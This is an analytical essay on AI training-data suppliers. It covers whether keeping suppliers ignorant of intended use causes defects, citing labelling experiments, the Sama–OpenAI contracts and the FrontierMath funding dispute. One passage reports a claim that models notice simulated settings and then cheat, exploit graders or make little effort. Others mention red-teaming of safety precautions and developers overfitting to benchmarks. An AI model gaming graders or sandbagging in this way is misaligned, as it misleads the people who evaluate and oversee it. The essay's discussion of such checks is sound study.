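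Revealing its model's weaknesses is harder for a developer. In the talk published by AI Engineer, Sean Cai described testing leading models on finance tasks from three suppliers. On one task, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored within three points of each other, but GPT-5.5 was better at arithmetic and Opus 4.8 was better at methodology. A supplier that knew only the total scores might offer both developers the same data, although Opus 4.8 needed more practice with arithmetic and GPT-5.5 with methodology. Cai did not publish the scoring scale or say how many times he ran the task, so his result is only an illustration.

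Unrealistic data comes only partly from not knowing the use. In *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly*, Wright argues that models notice when a setting looks fake and then cheat, exploit the grader or make little effort. Her examples of fake-looking data include nonsense email addresses and the same simple server configuration in every scenario. She is reporting her own experience and does not measure the effect. A supplier can give a company's employees plausible email addresses without any information from the developer, but it needs some to decide whether the company should have 20 employees or 20,000.

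Older research gives more direct evidence that data is worse when the people making it don't know its purpose. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for fields such as healthcare and conservation in India, the United States and four African countries. They found that 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a data problem causes more problems later.

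In an Indian healthcare project, doctors recorded medical tests for an AI system, but 25% to 30% of the recordings were unusable because they lasted less than ten minutes. The doctors did not want to continue the tests for that long, and the project's staff had to explain why the length mattered. Other interviewees also worked with data collectors who did not know what the AI system was for. This was mostly due to poor communication, since developers rarely trained the people who collected their data. A wildlife researcher in the United States received location data recorded every hour instead of every five minutes, because people often forgot to change a setting in an app. They might have been more careful if they had known the purpose, but a reminder in the app might also have helped.

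### Faults that would remain

Stale records, incomplete resets and silent timeouts are faults whether a developer wants an environment for training, testing or collecting examples. Preventing them mostly takes ordinary software engineering by the supplier. seanzcai complains that many suppliers treat quality control as a job for operations staff and have their engineers build individual environments for quick sales, rather than write automatic checks that would catch faults in every environment.

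Growth makes quality control harder. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Another said that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality kept the company from earning more. A supplier that expands from 50 contractors to 500 needs many more capable reviewers, even if the developer has fully explained the intended use.

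Contractors can also cheat, and knowing what a task is for does not remove the temptation. A contractor paid $200 for a task that takes four hours can earn the same money in ten minutes by submitting a chatbot's answer. A researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain asked how a supplier could be sure that its contractors weren't "just using LLMs" (large language models) to do the work.

Sambasivan and colleagues found similar problems with incentives. An Indian community health worker earned 3,000 rupees a month regardless of data quality, and eventually lost the motivation to collect data well. Some field workers invented data when they received no extra pay or were paid by the item. Generous payments sometimes led people to collect too many examples of one kind.

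Developers' haste may be another cause. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) discusses the view that developers had been using very poor environments because they could not find enough good ones quickly. The post argues that better environments are unlikely to suddenly speed up AI progress, partly because their quality was already improving. A shortage of good environments could still explain many buggy website copies without any secrecy. If a developer wants 200 environments within a month and only a few companies can build them properly, it will probably receive some bad ones.

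### Faults that come from the buyer's ignorance

Cai divides data into records of real work and examples that suppliers hire experts to invent. He thinks invented examples are useful for teaching a model basic skills, but that teaching it professional work requires real records. He also claims that "everybody" in the industry sells invented examples as real ones.

Real and invented records can teach a model different things even if the files look alike. Suppose a developer orders records of accountants looking for errors in a company's books. A contractor who fakes a record by planting an error knows where to look and finds it in six steps. A real accountant might first follow two false leads and ask a colleague for a missing invoice. A model trained on the invented record gets little practice in recovering from a wrong guess. Telling the supplier more about the intended use would not prevent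 this fraud, since the supplier already knows that the developer wants real records.

Some mislabelling may be an honest misunderstanding, since a supplier can take "real" to mean "realistic". According to seanzcai, developers' own data teams can add to the confusion when they relay messages between researchers and the supplier. A direct conversation between the researchers and the supplier about the data's purpose would probably help.

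A supplier can also document where its data came from, who made it and how it checked the work. Such records are useful even when everyone is honest. One robotics project described by Sambasivan and colleagues lost four months of medical data because documentation was missing and collaborators changed the data's format without understanding how the project used it. In an ocean project, the team kept notes so detailed that they recorded the time of a lunch break, and that note later helped explain a fault and saved a large part of the dataset.

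Developers may also not know whether a test measures anything useful. This helps some suppliers sell them data for raising scores on unrealistic tests that the suppliers made themselves. In the talk published by AI Engineer, Cai says these suppliers hire experts to invent plausible tasks with a chatbot's help and then solve them. The suppliers keep the tasks on which a leading model's answer differs from the expert's and present these as a difficult test.

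Selecting tasks this way picks up the experts' mistakes as well as the model's. Suppose a supplier starts with 1,000 tasks, the model answers 90% correctly, the expert answers 95% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model is wrong and the expert right on 95 tasks, while the expert is wrong and the model right on 45. Leaving aside the few tasks that both get wrong, the official answer is wrong in about a third of the selected tasks. If the model improves to 98%, the numbers become 19 and 49, and nearly three-quarters of the official answers are wrong. A developer that buys data to raise its score on such a test could make its model worse.

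A developer with its own experts could find this by checking a sample of the answers. One that relies on the supplier's experts may see only a low score and conclude that its model needs more data. Secrecy contributes to the problem, because a supplier that can't see a developer's real failures has to find another way to show that its data is needed. But knowing the use could also make the problem worse. If a supplier learned that a developer judged data mainly by the score on one test, it would have even more reason to make data for that test.

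Cai ended the talk by announcing a business that helps companies make money from their own data and use RL, so he would benefit if developers lost confidence in invented examples. He gave no figures for how often suppliers mislabel data or sell it to improve scores on their own tests. OpenAI's audits also suggest that real work is not always better material. The programming tasks in both benchmarks came from real projects, and many were faulty because the original instructions and tests did not match.

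### How much of the problem is due to secrecy?

No published study appears to measure what share of defects arises because suppliers don't know how their data will be used. The closest evidence comes from Sambasivan and colleagues, who interviewed people who built AI systems. Of those interviewed, 32.1% had experienced problems caused by conflicting incentives, a category that includes data collectors not knowing the purpose of their work. But the category also includes low pay and extra duties for busy nurses, and the figure counts affected interviewees rather than faulty data. The interviewees may also have been more inclined to blame the data collectors than themselves.

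Problems on the developers' side were also common. In the same study, 43.4% of participants had problems because they knew too little about the subject their system dealt with, and 20.8% because of poor documentation. Some participants belonged to more than one group, so these percentages do not show what share of the problems each cause accounts for.

A developer could investigate which faults come from not knowing the use by giving the same order to 20 suppliers, telling half of them the intended use, and comparing the faults in what they deliver. It would first have to decide what counts as a fault, which can be difficult even inside one organisation. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) cites earlier interviews with ten people who worked with datasets at a single organisation. Quality was a priority there, but the interviewees had no shared definition of it and often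 judged it by informal inspection.

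## What changes when the people making the data are told its purpose

Contractors usually know even less about the intended use than the supplier that hires them. Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 of them for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, an article for The Verge and New York Magazine. One, whom he calls Katya, had struggled to find work in content marketing after AI automated much of it, and took a job with Mercor. She joined hundreds of people writing chatbot questions, ideal answers, and checklists for grading other answers. Each task took several hours. Nobody told her whose model it was or what the project was for. Work stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that the project was over.

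### What contractors know and what they guess

Projects have code names, and contractors who discover the customer's identity are not allowed to tell anyone, even their colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets them describe their work only in terms such as "providing expertise in XYZ domain to improve models for a top AI lab". Some contractors are so afraid of losing their jobs that they replace the code names with their own on public forums, calling a project named "Raven" "Poe", for example.

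Workers can still infer a lot from the tasks themselves. In her next job, Katya rated conversations between a chatbot and what seemed to be real users, many of them people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. She could guess who used the product, but not whether her ratings would train the model or test it. Another contractor, Ernest, marked the exact millisecond at which people in audio clips started and stopped speaking. Many clips included someone saying "huh" or "I see" to a chatbot, so he assumed he was helping a model hold more natural conversations.

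Some contractors know more. The roughly 5,000 people who tagged Instagram videos for a Mercor project knew it was for Meta. The television writer who wrote *I Work in Hollywood* works for several suppliers and belongs to a red team, a group that tries to get past a model's safety precautions. That job would be hard to do without knowing its purpose.

Contractors who don't know what a project involves can't properly decide whether to take it. A lawsuit against Mercor alleges that one man accepted a project and only then learned that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts. He could lose access to future work if he refused. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) reports a survey of online workers in which nearly a third wanted warnings that named the kind of offensive content in a task. Such a warning doesn't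 have to identify the customer or its model.

Suppliers cannot always explain a project to their contractors, even if they want to. A senior employee of a large supplier told Dzieza that developers "want to keep us in the dark", so the supplier keeps its contractors in the dark too. Sometimes the developer is looking for a better price, and sometimes it does not yet know what data it needs. It may also pause a project to test the first batch, and contractors cannot tell whether the work has paused for testing or the supplier has lost the contract. After the test, the developer may ask for a different kind of expert or cancel.

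Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that projects can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. This may explain the cancellations, but it doesn't explain why nobody told Katya what the work was for.

### Do people work harder when they know the purpose?

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested this on 2,471 workers in the United States and India. They hired the workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid jobs, without telling them it was an experiment. Each worker watched an instructional video, passed a quiz and then clicked as close as possible to the centre of each of 90 objects in a medical image. An image took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, the second 9, and so on down to 2, and workers could stop after any image.

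Chandler and Kapelner randomly divided the workers into three groups. The first group watched a video that thanked them and explained that they would be marking tumour cells for researchers who had more images than they could handle. The second group's video called the cells "objects of interest" and gave no reason for the work. Workers in the third group also got no reason, and were told that their labels would be discarded.

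| | Knew they were marking tumour cells | Knew no purpose | Knew their work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Marked five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average earnings per hour | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Knowing the purpose raised participation by about 4.6 percentage points. Telling people that their work would be discarded reduced participation by about 4 points, though this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

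The effect on quantity was larger. The share of workers who marked at least five images rose by 8.5 percentage points, or nearly a quarter. With the higher participation included, 100 people who accepted the job and knew its purpose marked about 574 images on average, compared with 466 for 100 people who didn't know it.

Telling workers the purpose hardly changed the quality of their work. The table shows a difference of 2.5 points between workers who knew the purpose and those who didn't, but that figure counts every worker equally. When Chandler and Kapelner compared individual images, the gain was only 0.7 points and could easily have been due to chance. However, workers who expected their labels to be discarded found 7.2 points fewer cells than those who knew no purpose, a highly significant difference.

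The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the purpose, because the workers who were told it were also thanked. But some of the workers who weren't supposed to know the purpose guessed at it. One wrote that they had "assumed the 'objects' were cells". Such guesses would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

A supplier that explained the purpose of simple labelling could therefore expect more work from the same recruits, but not much better work. An honest explanation could even make the work worse, because developers expect to discard more of their early batches of preference data than later ones, and contractors who knew this might take less care. The drop would probably be smaller than in the experiment, where discarded work also went unchecked, because a contractor writing a trial batch for Mercor still has to satisfy a reviewer.

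### Labels that are right for one use and wrong for another

Knowing what the data is for can also change what counts as the right answer. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers about clothes, school meals, dogs and online comments. For each topic, they invented a rule that prohibited anything with one of three features. For example, an apartment building's rule might exclude large dogs, and the rule for school meals excluded meals high in sugar.

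Some workers saw three factual questions, such as whether a dog was large, but not the rule that the object might break. A yes to any of the questions counted as breaking the rule. Other workers saw the rule, decided whether the object broke it, and then chose the features that justified their decision. Each subject had 2,000 images or pieces of text, and 20 people judged each item by each method. Logically, both methods should give the same result.

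Workers' answers to factual questions produced more violations than the other method did on all four subjects (clothes, meals, dogs and comments). The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, but between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different results for 37.8% of the meals, and for 63.3% of the meals on which the workers answering factual questions disagreed most. For comments, the figure was only 3.5%.

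Suppose 12 out of 20 people say a spaniel is large, but only 8 out of 20 say its owner has broken the rule against large dogs. A system that follows the majority would ban the dog if it used the factual labels and allow it if it used the direct judgments. Nobody has made a careless mistake, and hiring 200 people instead of 20 would measure both percentages more precisely without removing the difference between them.

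Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious when a mistake could harm someone. Suppose a worker is 60% sure that the spaniel is large. If the question is only about its size, "yes" is the better answer. But if the worker thinks wrongly accusing an owner is twice as bad as missing a violation, they should report a violation only when they are at least 67% sure. The same worker would therefore say that the dog is large but the owner has not broken the rule. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

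The researchers tested whether the workers simply lacked context. They repeated the factual questions with a description of the situation, such as whether a dog would be out of place in a small indoor space. This did not significantly change the answers for dogs and meals. For comments, it increased the share of texts on which factual labels and direct judgments differed, from about 4% to 10%. Adding a sentence about the setting was therefore no substitute for asking workers for the judgment directly.

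*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites the study as evidence that people label differently when they know how their labels will be used. This claim goes slightly beyond what the experiment tested, since it mainly changed the question people were asked. The practical lesson for a developer is similar, because a supplier that does not know how the data will be used may ask its contractors the wrong question.

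Balagopalan and colleagues also trained one set of models on the factual labels and another on the direct judgments, then tested how well each set predicted direct judgments of new examples. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. Training on factual labels hurt performance about as much as replacing 20% to 40% of the labels with random errors, or removing 50% to 95% of the training data.

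If the same were true of a $1 million order, the developer could have got equally good results from $50,000 to $500,000 of data collected using the right question. The comparison is rough because the models were small and had at most 2,000 examples to learn from. A developer with millions of examples might lose much less by removing half of them. Factual labels would still be a problem, since more of them would teach the model the same excessive strictness.

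Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that anyone who sells or publishes a dataset disclose the exact questions the labellers answered. A developer could then notice, without revealing anything in return, that a supplier had asked about facts when the developer needed judgments. But unless the supplier showed it the questions first, the developer would learn of the problem only after paying for the work.

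### Context, instructions and agreement

Online workers often want to know more about the purpose of their tasks. Huang, Fleisig and Klein asked Mechanical Turk workers what would have helped with questions that confused them, such as those about the sentiment of a text. The most common choice was the purpose of the question (69.1%), ahead of more context (50%) and the platform that would use the answers (34.9%). The researchers discarded 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete. They conclude that explaining how the answers will be used helps workers give good ones, but a survey can only show that workers think so.

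Experiments have more mixed results, partly because "context" can mean several things. Sometimes it means facts about the material. Fleisig and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judged hate speech differently once they knew the author's probable race or dialect. A remark that sounds insulting from a stranger can be friendly between members of the same group, so someone who doesn't know the author's group may mislabel it even if they understand the project well.

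Context can also mean what a user wants. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), people compared AI models' answers to vague questions, and some also saw follow-up questions and answers that clarified the user's needs. This context changed how often one model beat another, sometimes substantially. It also seemed to help evaluators avoid judging by superficial qualities. For example, an evaluator comparing exercise plans might prefer the longer one, but an evaluator who knows the user has a bad knee can check whether the plans include running. A developer can provide such context without revealing which model it is training or what it will do with the results.

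A developer may also want people to judge in a way that suits its training method. Suppose two robots are crossing a room. One has collected more points so far, but the other is in a better position to collect points later. An algorithm that assumes people prefer the first robot will misinterpret the choice of someone who is thinking ahead and prefers the second. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes three ways to encourage people to judge as the algorithm assumes: showing them information about the score the model is supposed to learn, training them to judge in a particular way, and changing the wording of the question.

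Changing the wording made people's choices fit the intended pattern better, but the effect was significant only for some patterns and settings. Showing people the score was mainly a proof of concept, since a developer that already knew the right score would not need to learn it from them. According to the paper, most work on language models compares single answers instead of sequences of actions, so these differences matter less there. They could matter more for AI agents, whose work takes many steps.

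Detailed instructions can replace some knowledge of the purpose. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports an experiment in which 307 people labelled images. Those given clear rules were 14% more accurate than those given vague standards. The difference is like that between "mark every vehicle with at least two visible wheels" and "mark the vehicles that matter". A person can follow the first without knowing what the images are for, but to follow the second they would need to know whether the images will train a parking camera or a self-driving car.

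Better instructions can also lead labellers to agree on wrong answers. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), people looked for undisclosed advertising on social media, with or without explanations written by ChatGPT. The explanations increased absolute agreement by about 17%. They also helped people identify more of the sponsored posts, but the paper warns that people may have relied on the cues the explanations mentioned. For example, if the explanations always mention discount codes, everyone may spot the posts with codes and miss one in which an influencer praises a free hotel room.

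### What carries over to expert work

Most of these experiments used short jobs that required no special training. Katya's first project paid much better, and a single task took her several hours. The effect on participation that Chandler and Kapelner found may matter less for such work. When a Mercor project ends, thousands of people may apply for the next one, and Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three. A supplier with so many applicants does not need to explain the purpose to attract more, but one that needs ten specialists in a rare disease might.

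Expert contractors also have less freedom to slow down or stop. Mercor tracks their time with monitoring software, and several told Dzieza that managers threatened to remove people who worked too slowly. Explaining the project to a contractor who is already working unpaid hours to meet a target is unlikely to make them produce more.

Knowing the purpose may even discourage some of them. Most people would be glad to help cancer researchers, but many of Dzieza's interviewees were training AI to do work they used to do themselves. One of them, Chris, had lost a recurring job drafting television episodes and later found out that the company was using ChatGPT instead. He then accepted an offer from Mercor to write a science-fiction screenplay for an AI company. He already had a fair idea of its purpose, but he needed the money. Telling him that the screenplay would help a model replace more writers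 probably wouldn't have made him work harder.

Knowing the purpose can be more useful to an expert deciding what to write than to the workers in Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, who had to find the centre of a cell, which is in the same place whatever the image is for. A lawyer who has to write 20 questions about employment contracts has many more decisions to make. If the model will serve small-business owners, the questions should be in plain language and leave out details that a layperson would forget to mention. If it will serve law firms, they should include the full contract and ask for a draft clause. A lawyer who doesn't know which group the model will serve could write excellent questions that are wrong for the customer.

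The developer could put all this in the instructions, but it is hard to write rules for every choice an expert makes. *Feeding the machine* quotes Brendan Foody of Mercor as saying that rubrics have to be "super granular". A supplier of consulting data might list every industry, every service in each industry, and every type of report. An expert with that list would still have to decide how blunt to be with a client who has made a bad decision. Chris told Dzieza that contractors who asked their young managers for guidance could get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes with the words "Use your judgment". That advice doesn't much help someone who doesn't know what the work is for.

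Balagopalan and colleagues' result probably carries over better than Chandler and Kapelner's, because many experts now split a judgment into separate questions. A doctor who writes a rubric turns "Is this good advice?" into items such as "mentions the correct dose" and "recommends a follow-up appointment". An answer could satisfy every item and still be something the doctor would not want a frightened patient to read. The doctor may miss this without knowing that the model will talk to patients rather than other doctors.

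The error could also spread widely. People in the industry told the reporters that developers order tens or hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. Many of the mistakes made by 500 doctors will cancel out if they are different, but if all 500 doctors assume that the reader is a colleague, the model will learn to write for the wrong audience. A supplier could test for this cheaply by also asking a few doctors to judge whole answers and checking whether their judgments match the rubric scores, but it would still have to tell those doctors who the answers were for.

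Contractors who know exactly what a supplier wants may still cheat if they run out of time. One retail expert had to make a model fail by inventing requests for inventory dashboards. After her target time fell from eight hours per task to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots for help.

Payment rules can also work against the data's purpose. Another contractor, who has a master's degree in linguistics, found that models were getting harder to stump, even with questions about obscure theories and Indigenous languages. He went from having three or four rubrics accepted a week to one at most. If a supplier accepts only questions that the model gets wrong, contractors have a reason to look for more obscure ones, whether or not anybody would ask them. Telling contractors that the developer wants to help ordinary students would not change this unless the supplier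 also accepted ordinary questions.

### When knowing the purpose biases the data

A developer might reasonably fear that telling contractors what their data is for will change how they behave. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, found that it can. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything, so someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero.

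The study had 213 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis, where the three researchers work. Participants who were told beforehand that their decisions would help train an AI rejected unfair offers more often than the others did, even when the AI's training could not benefit them. Rejecting an offer meant giving up money, so they were in effect paying to teach the AI that unfair offers are unacceptable.

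*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports five further experiments by the same researchers, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the university's summary. Again, players who thought they were training AI held out for a fairer share, and they kept doing so after learning that their decisions would no longer be used for training. A supplier therefore might not be able to undo the effect by telling contractors that the next project has a different purpose.

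Whether this is a bias depends on the intended use. If a developer wants to predict how people bargain over a used car, data from these players would make people seem more principled than they are. If the developer wants an AI that treats people fairly, the same data may be better than a record of what people accept when they need the money. A supplier that does not know the intended use cannot tell whether to correct for the effect.

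Contractors for companies like Mercor already know that they are training or testing AI, so hiding the customer's name would not prevent whatever effect that knowledge has on their data. Telling them more could add other biases. If contractors learn that a developer is worried about flattery, they may see flattery in ordinary politeness. If they know that the developer hopes its new model will beat the old one, they may favor the new one when they are unsure.

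A developer can avoid the second problem by explaining what makes a good answer but not which model wrote it. Similarly, doctors in clinical trials know which disease they are treating but often not which patients are receiving the new drug. The supplier can also divide the work so that the people who write questions know which weakness the developer wants to investigate, while those who judge the answers know only who the users are.

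A supplier that tells its contractors what the data is for can check whether the explanation has changed their judgments. In an order for 10,000 comparisons between a new model and another, the supplier could ask a separate group of contractors, who do not know the purpose, to repeat 500 of them. If those who know the purpose prefer the new model 60% of the time and the others prefer it 50% of the time, the difference is probably too large to be chance. The check would not show which group was right, since the contractors who know the purpose may be biased or may simply understand better what the users need. To find out, the developer would have to look at the comparisons on which the two groups disagree.

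## Sama and FrontierMath: two OpenAI orders with disputed or delayed disclosure

Suppliers and developers rarely publish what they told each other about an order, but two of OpenAI's orders are exceptions because both led to public disputes. In 2021 and 2022 Sama, a San Francisco company that employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India, labelled harmful text for OpenAI and then began collecting harmful images. In 2024 Epoch AI gathered hard mathematics problems for FrontierMath, a test that OpenAI paid for.

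### Sama's text contracts

GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, was trained on internet text and sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist remarks. OpenAI needed labelled examples of such text to train another model to recognise it. From November 2021 it sent Sama tens of thousands of passages to label. Perrigo (2023) investigated what followed for Time magazine in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drawing on hundreds of pages of internal documents, interviews with four Sama employees and statements from both companies.

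OpenAI told Perrigo that the work contributed to a detector that became part of ChatGPT, and to removing harmful text from training data. The detector calls for slightly more careful labelling, because a filter that blocks every doubtful answer will annoy users, whereas a developer can discard every doubtful passage from its training data and lose little.

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen people worked in three teams, one for each subject. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the labellers took home about $1.32 to $2 of that, according to Perrigo. Sama put their pay at $1.46 to $3.74 and said the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

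Perrigo quotes no clause about the purpose of the labels and does not report whether Sama's managers or labellers knew the labels were for a filter. At least some labellers knew who the customer was. In March 2022 one of them asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a fictional story of sexual violence in which a character's consent became ambiguous. The choice of label hardly mattered if OpenAI wanted to block all explicit text, but a filter meant to block only sexual violence had to classify passages like this one correctly. The document contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

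Guessing at such passages can do more harm than guessing at obvious ones. Huang and colleagues mention that OpenAI, in other work on content moderation, selected user traffic on which an existing classifier's predictions were uncertain, had it labeled, and retrained the classifier. Many examples chosen this way will be hard to label, and a supplier that doesn't know where the developer sets the boundary between categories will make most of its mistakes on the examples the developer most needs.

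The pace of work may have been a bigger threat to quality. Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. At 250, a labeller would have had just over two minutes for each passage. Some passages had well over 1,000 words, which most people need at least four minutes to read. OpenAI said it set no productivity targets, so any such quota presumably came from Sama.

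All four employees said the work had left them mentally scarred, and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI had understood that labellers could refuse work without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited. If the employees' account is right, OpenAI knew little about how Sama was making the data.

### The image trial

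In February 2022 Sama started a trial for a separate project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered a first batch of 1,400, and OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents an image. A billing document sorted the images by OpenAI's category codes, including C4, the code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI did not tell Perrigo why it wanted the images, saying only that labelling harmful images was necessary for making its tools safer.

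The two companies give different accounts of how this happened. Sama said its agreement did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering "some illegal categories" only after work had begun. OpenAI said it had never intended Sama to collect C4 images and did not need them for its filters. It called the episode a miscommunication and said it had corrected this as soon as Sama raised the matter. OpenAI's own statements are also hard to reconcile, since it first confirmed that the batch included C4 images, then said it had not opened the files and so could not confirm it.

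The additional instructions would probably settle the question, but Perrigo does not reproduce them. Both companies could be telling the truth. OpenAI might have sent its full list of codes so that Sama could sort whatever it found, and someone at Sama might have read it as a list of images to look for. The earlier contracts would have made this mistake easier, because the text that Sama labelled included descriptions of child sexual abuse. A manager who knew that the images were for another filter could have assumed that OpenAI wanted the same range of material. Telling Sama the general purpose might therefore not have prevented such a misunderstanding, and might even have encouraged it.

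Some people at Sama also knew much more than others. According to the company, the staff who dealt with OpenAI had not put the request through the proper channels, and its executives learned of the problem from the team in East Africa. Sama then stopped the trial, gave notice that it would cancel all its other work for OpenAI, dismissed the staff involved and introduced new checks on sales.

Four Sama employees said managers gave them another explanation, that the OpenAI work was ending because of a Time investigation into Sama's content moderation for Facebook. Time published the investigation on 14 February, and on 17 February Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The two explanations are compatible, since a company already facing criticism for exposing its workers to disturbing material had even more reason to drop a customer over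 illegal images.

Sama delivered its last labels in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end. OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000. Most of the labellers moved to other projects and stopped receiving a monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content. The rest lost their jobs. The most junior had a basic salary of about $170 a month, so the bonus had been nearly 30% of their basic pay and bonus combined. Labellers had told managers that the work, however unpleasant, supported their families.

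### FrontierMath: who paid and who could see the problems

The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath knew that their problems were for testing AI models, but many did not know who was paying or who would see their work.

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that the mathematicians signed confidentiality agreements and could not discuss the problems by email or write them up in common online editors. According to the post, most of them probably expected Epoch AI to keep the questions and answers entirely private.

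OpenAI already had a copy. On 20 December 2024 it announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems; no earlier model had solved more than 2%. About seven hours earlier the same day, Epoch AI had added a line to its paper that thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" but did not mention that OpenAI could see the problems.

In January 2025, after the LessWrong post had drawn attention to the terms, Epoch AI set them out in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI said OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal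 OpenAI's involvement, which it had requested before the test's launch in November and received only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

Tamay Besiroglu, who was then at Epoch AI and later co-wrote Mechanize's essay on task prices, had already apologised in a reply to the LessWrong post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access. Epoch AI later explained that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and it had told some of them this without naming the company. In a later statement, Epoch AI added that only those who explicitly asked had learned about the funding. Although the contract explains why Epoch AI did not name OpenAI, it does not explain why Epoch AI told so many of the mathematicians nothing about the funding.

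Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Several people who replied urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing. One of the mathematicians doubted this would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it kept the promise, and developers can train on data without noticing.

A promise not to train on the test would also leave OpenAI free to use it in other ways. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve 25% of such problems on average, and tests them all on 237 problems whose answers it has. The best version will probably score about 30% by chance. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, it exaggerates the model's ability, even though it trained on none of the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development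 of o3 at all. The timing supports this, since mathematicians began writing the problems only around September 2024, but it is little evidence about later models.

### What the held-out problems can detect

A held-out set is a part of a test that the developer cannot see. A model should do worse on this set if it has memorised answers to the visible problems, or if the developer chose it for its score on them. A held-out set is more useful than a promise alone because the supplier can compare the model's scores on the two sets of problems without access to the developer's records.

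Besiroglu wrote as though FrontierMath had such a set, but at about the same time Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said that it was still in development. So Epoch AI had no finished set for checking o3's score when OpenAI announced it.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that the planned set would be worthless because OpenAI would own and see all 50 problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them. A commenter on the LessWrong post cited a job advertisement offering $300 to $1,000 per problem. If solving a problem cost about as much as writing one, all 50 solutions would have cost $15,000 to $50,000, which would not have stopped OpenAI. Still, withholding the solutions makes accidental misuse less likely. A developer can't train on solutions it doesn't have, or automatically score 20 versions of a model without knowing the answers.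 OpenAI would have had to cheat deliberately, and the mathematicians it hired could have exposed it.

Romer also predicted, wrongly, that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI test o3 independently. In *OpenAI’s o3*, Crouse (2025) reported for TechRepublic that Epoch AI published its own results in April 2025, and that o3 did worse than OpenAI had claimed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives possible reasons, including that OpenAI may have used more computing power and that it tested an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290. The lower score is not evidence that o3 had memorised the answers. If o3 had memorised them, it should have done well in Epoch AI's test too, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems.

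OpenAI later commissioned a harder section, called Tier 4, and this time Epoch AI kept some of the problems to itself. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in the original section (Tiers 1–3) and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it could see 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. Romer's objection therefore still applied to the original section, but not to the 20 hidden problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a similar comparison for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro.

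| Model and section | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Both models did much better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting, or special adaptation to the problems available to OpenAI, in GPT-5.2 Pro's score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* had reported a similar pattern for GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems, five of them from the hidden 20.

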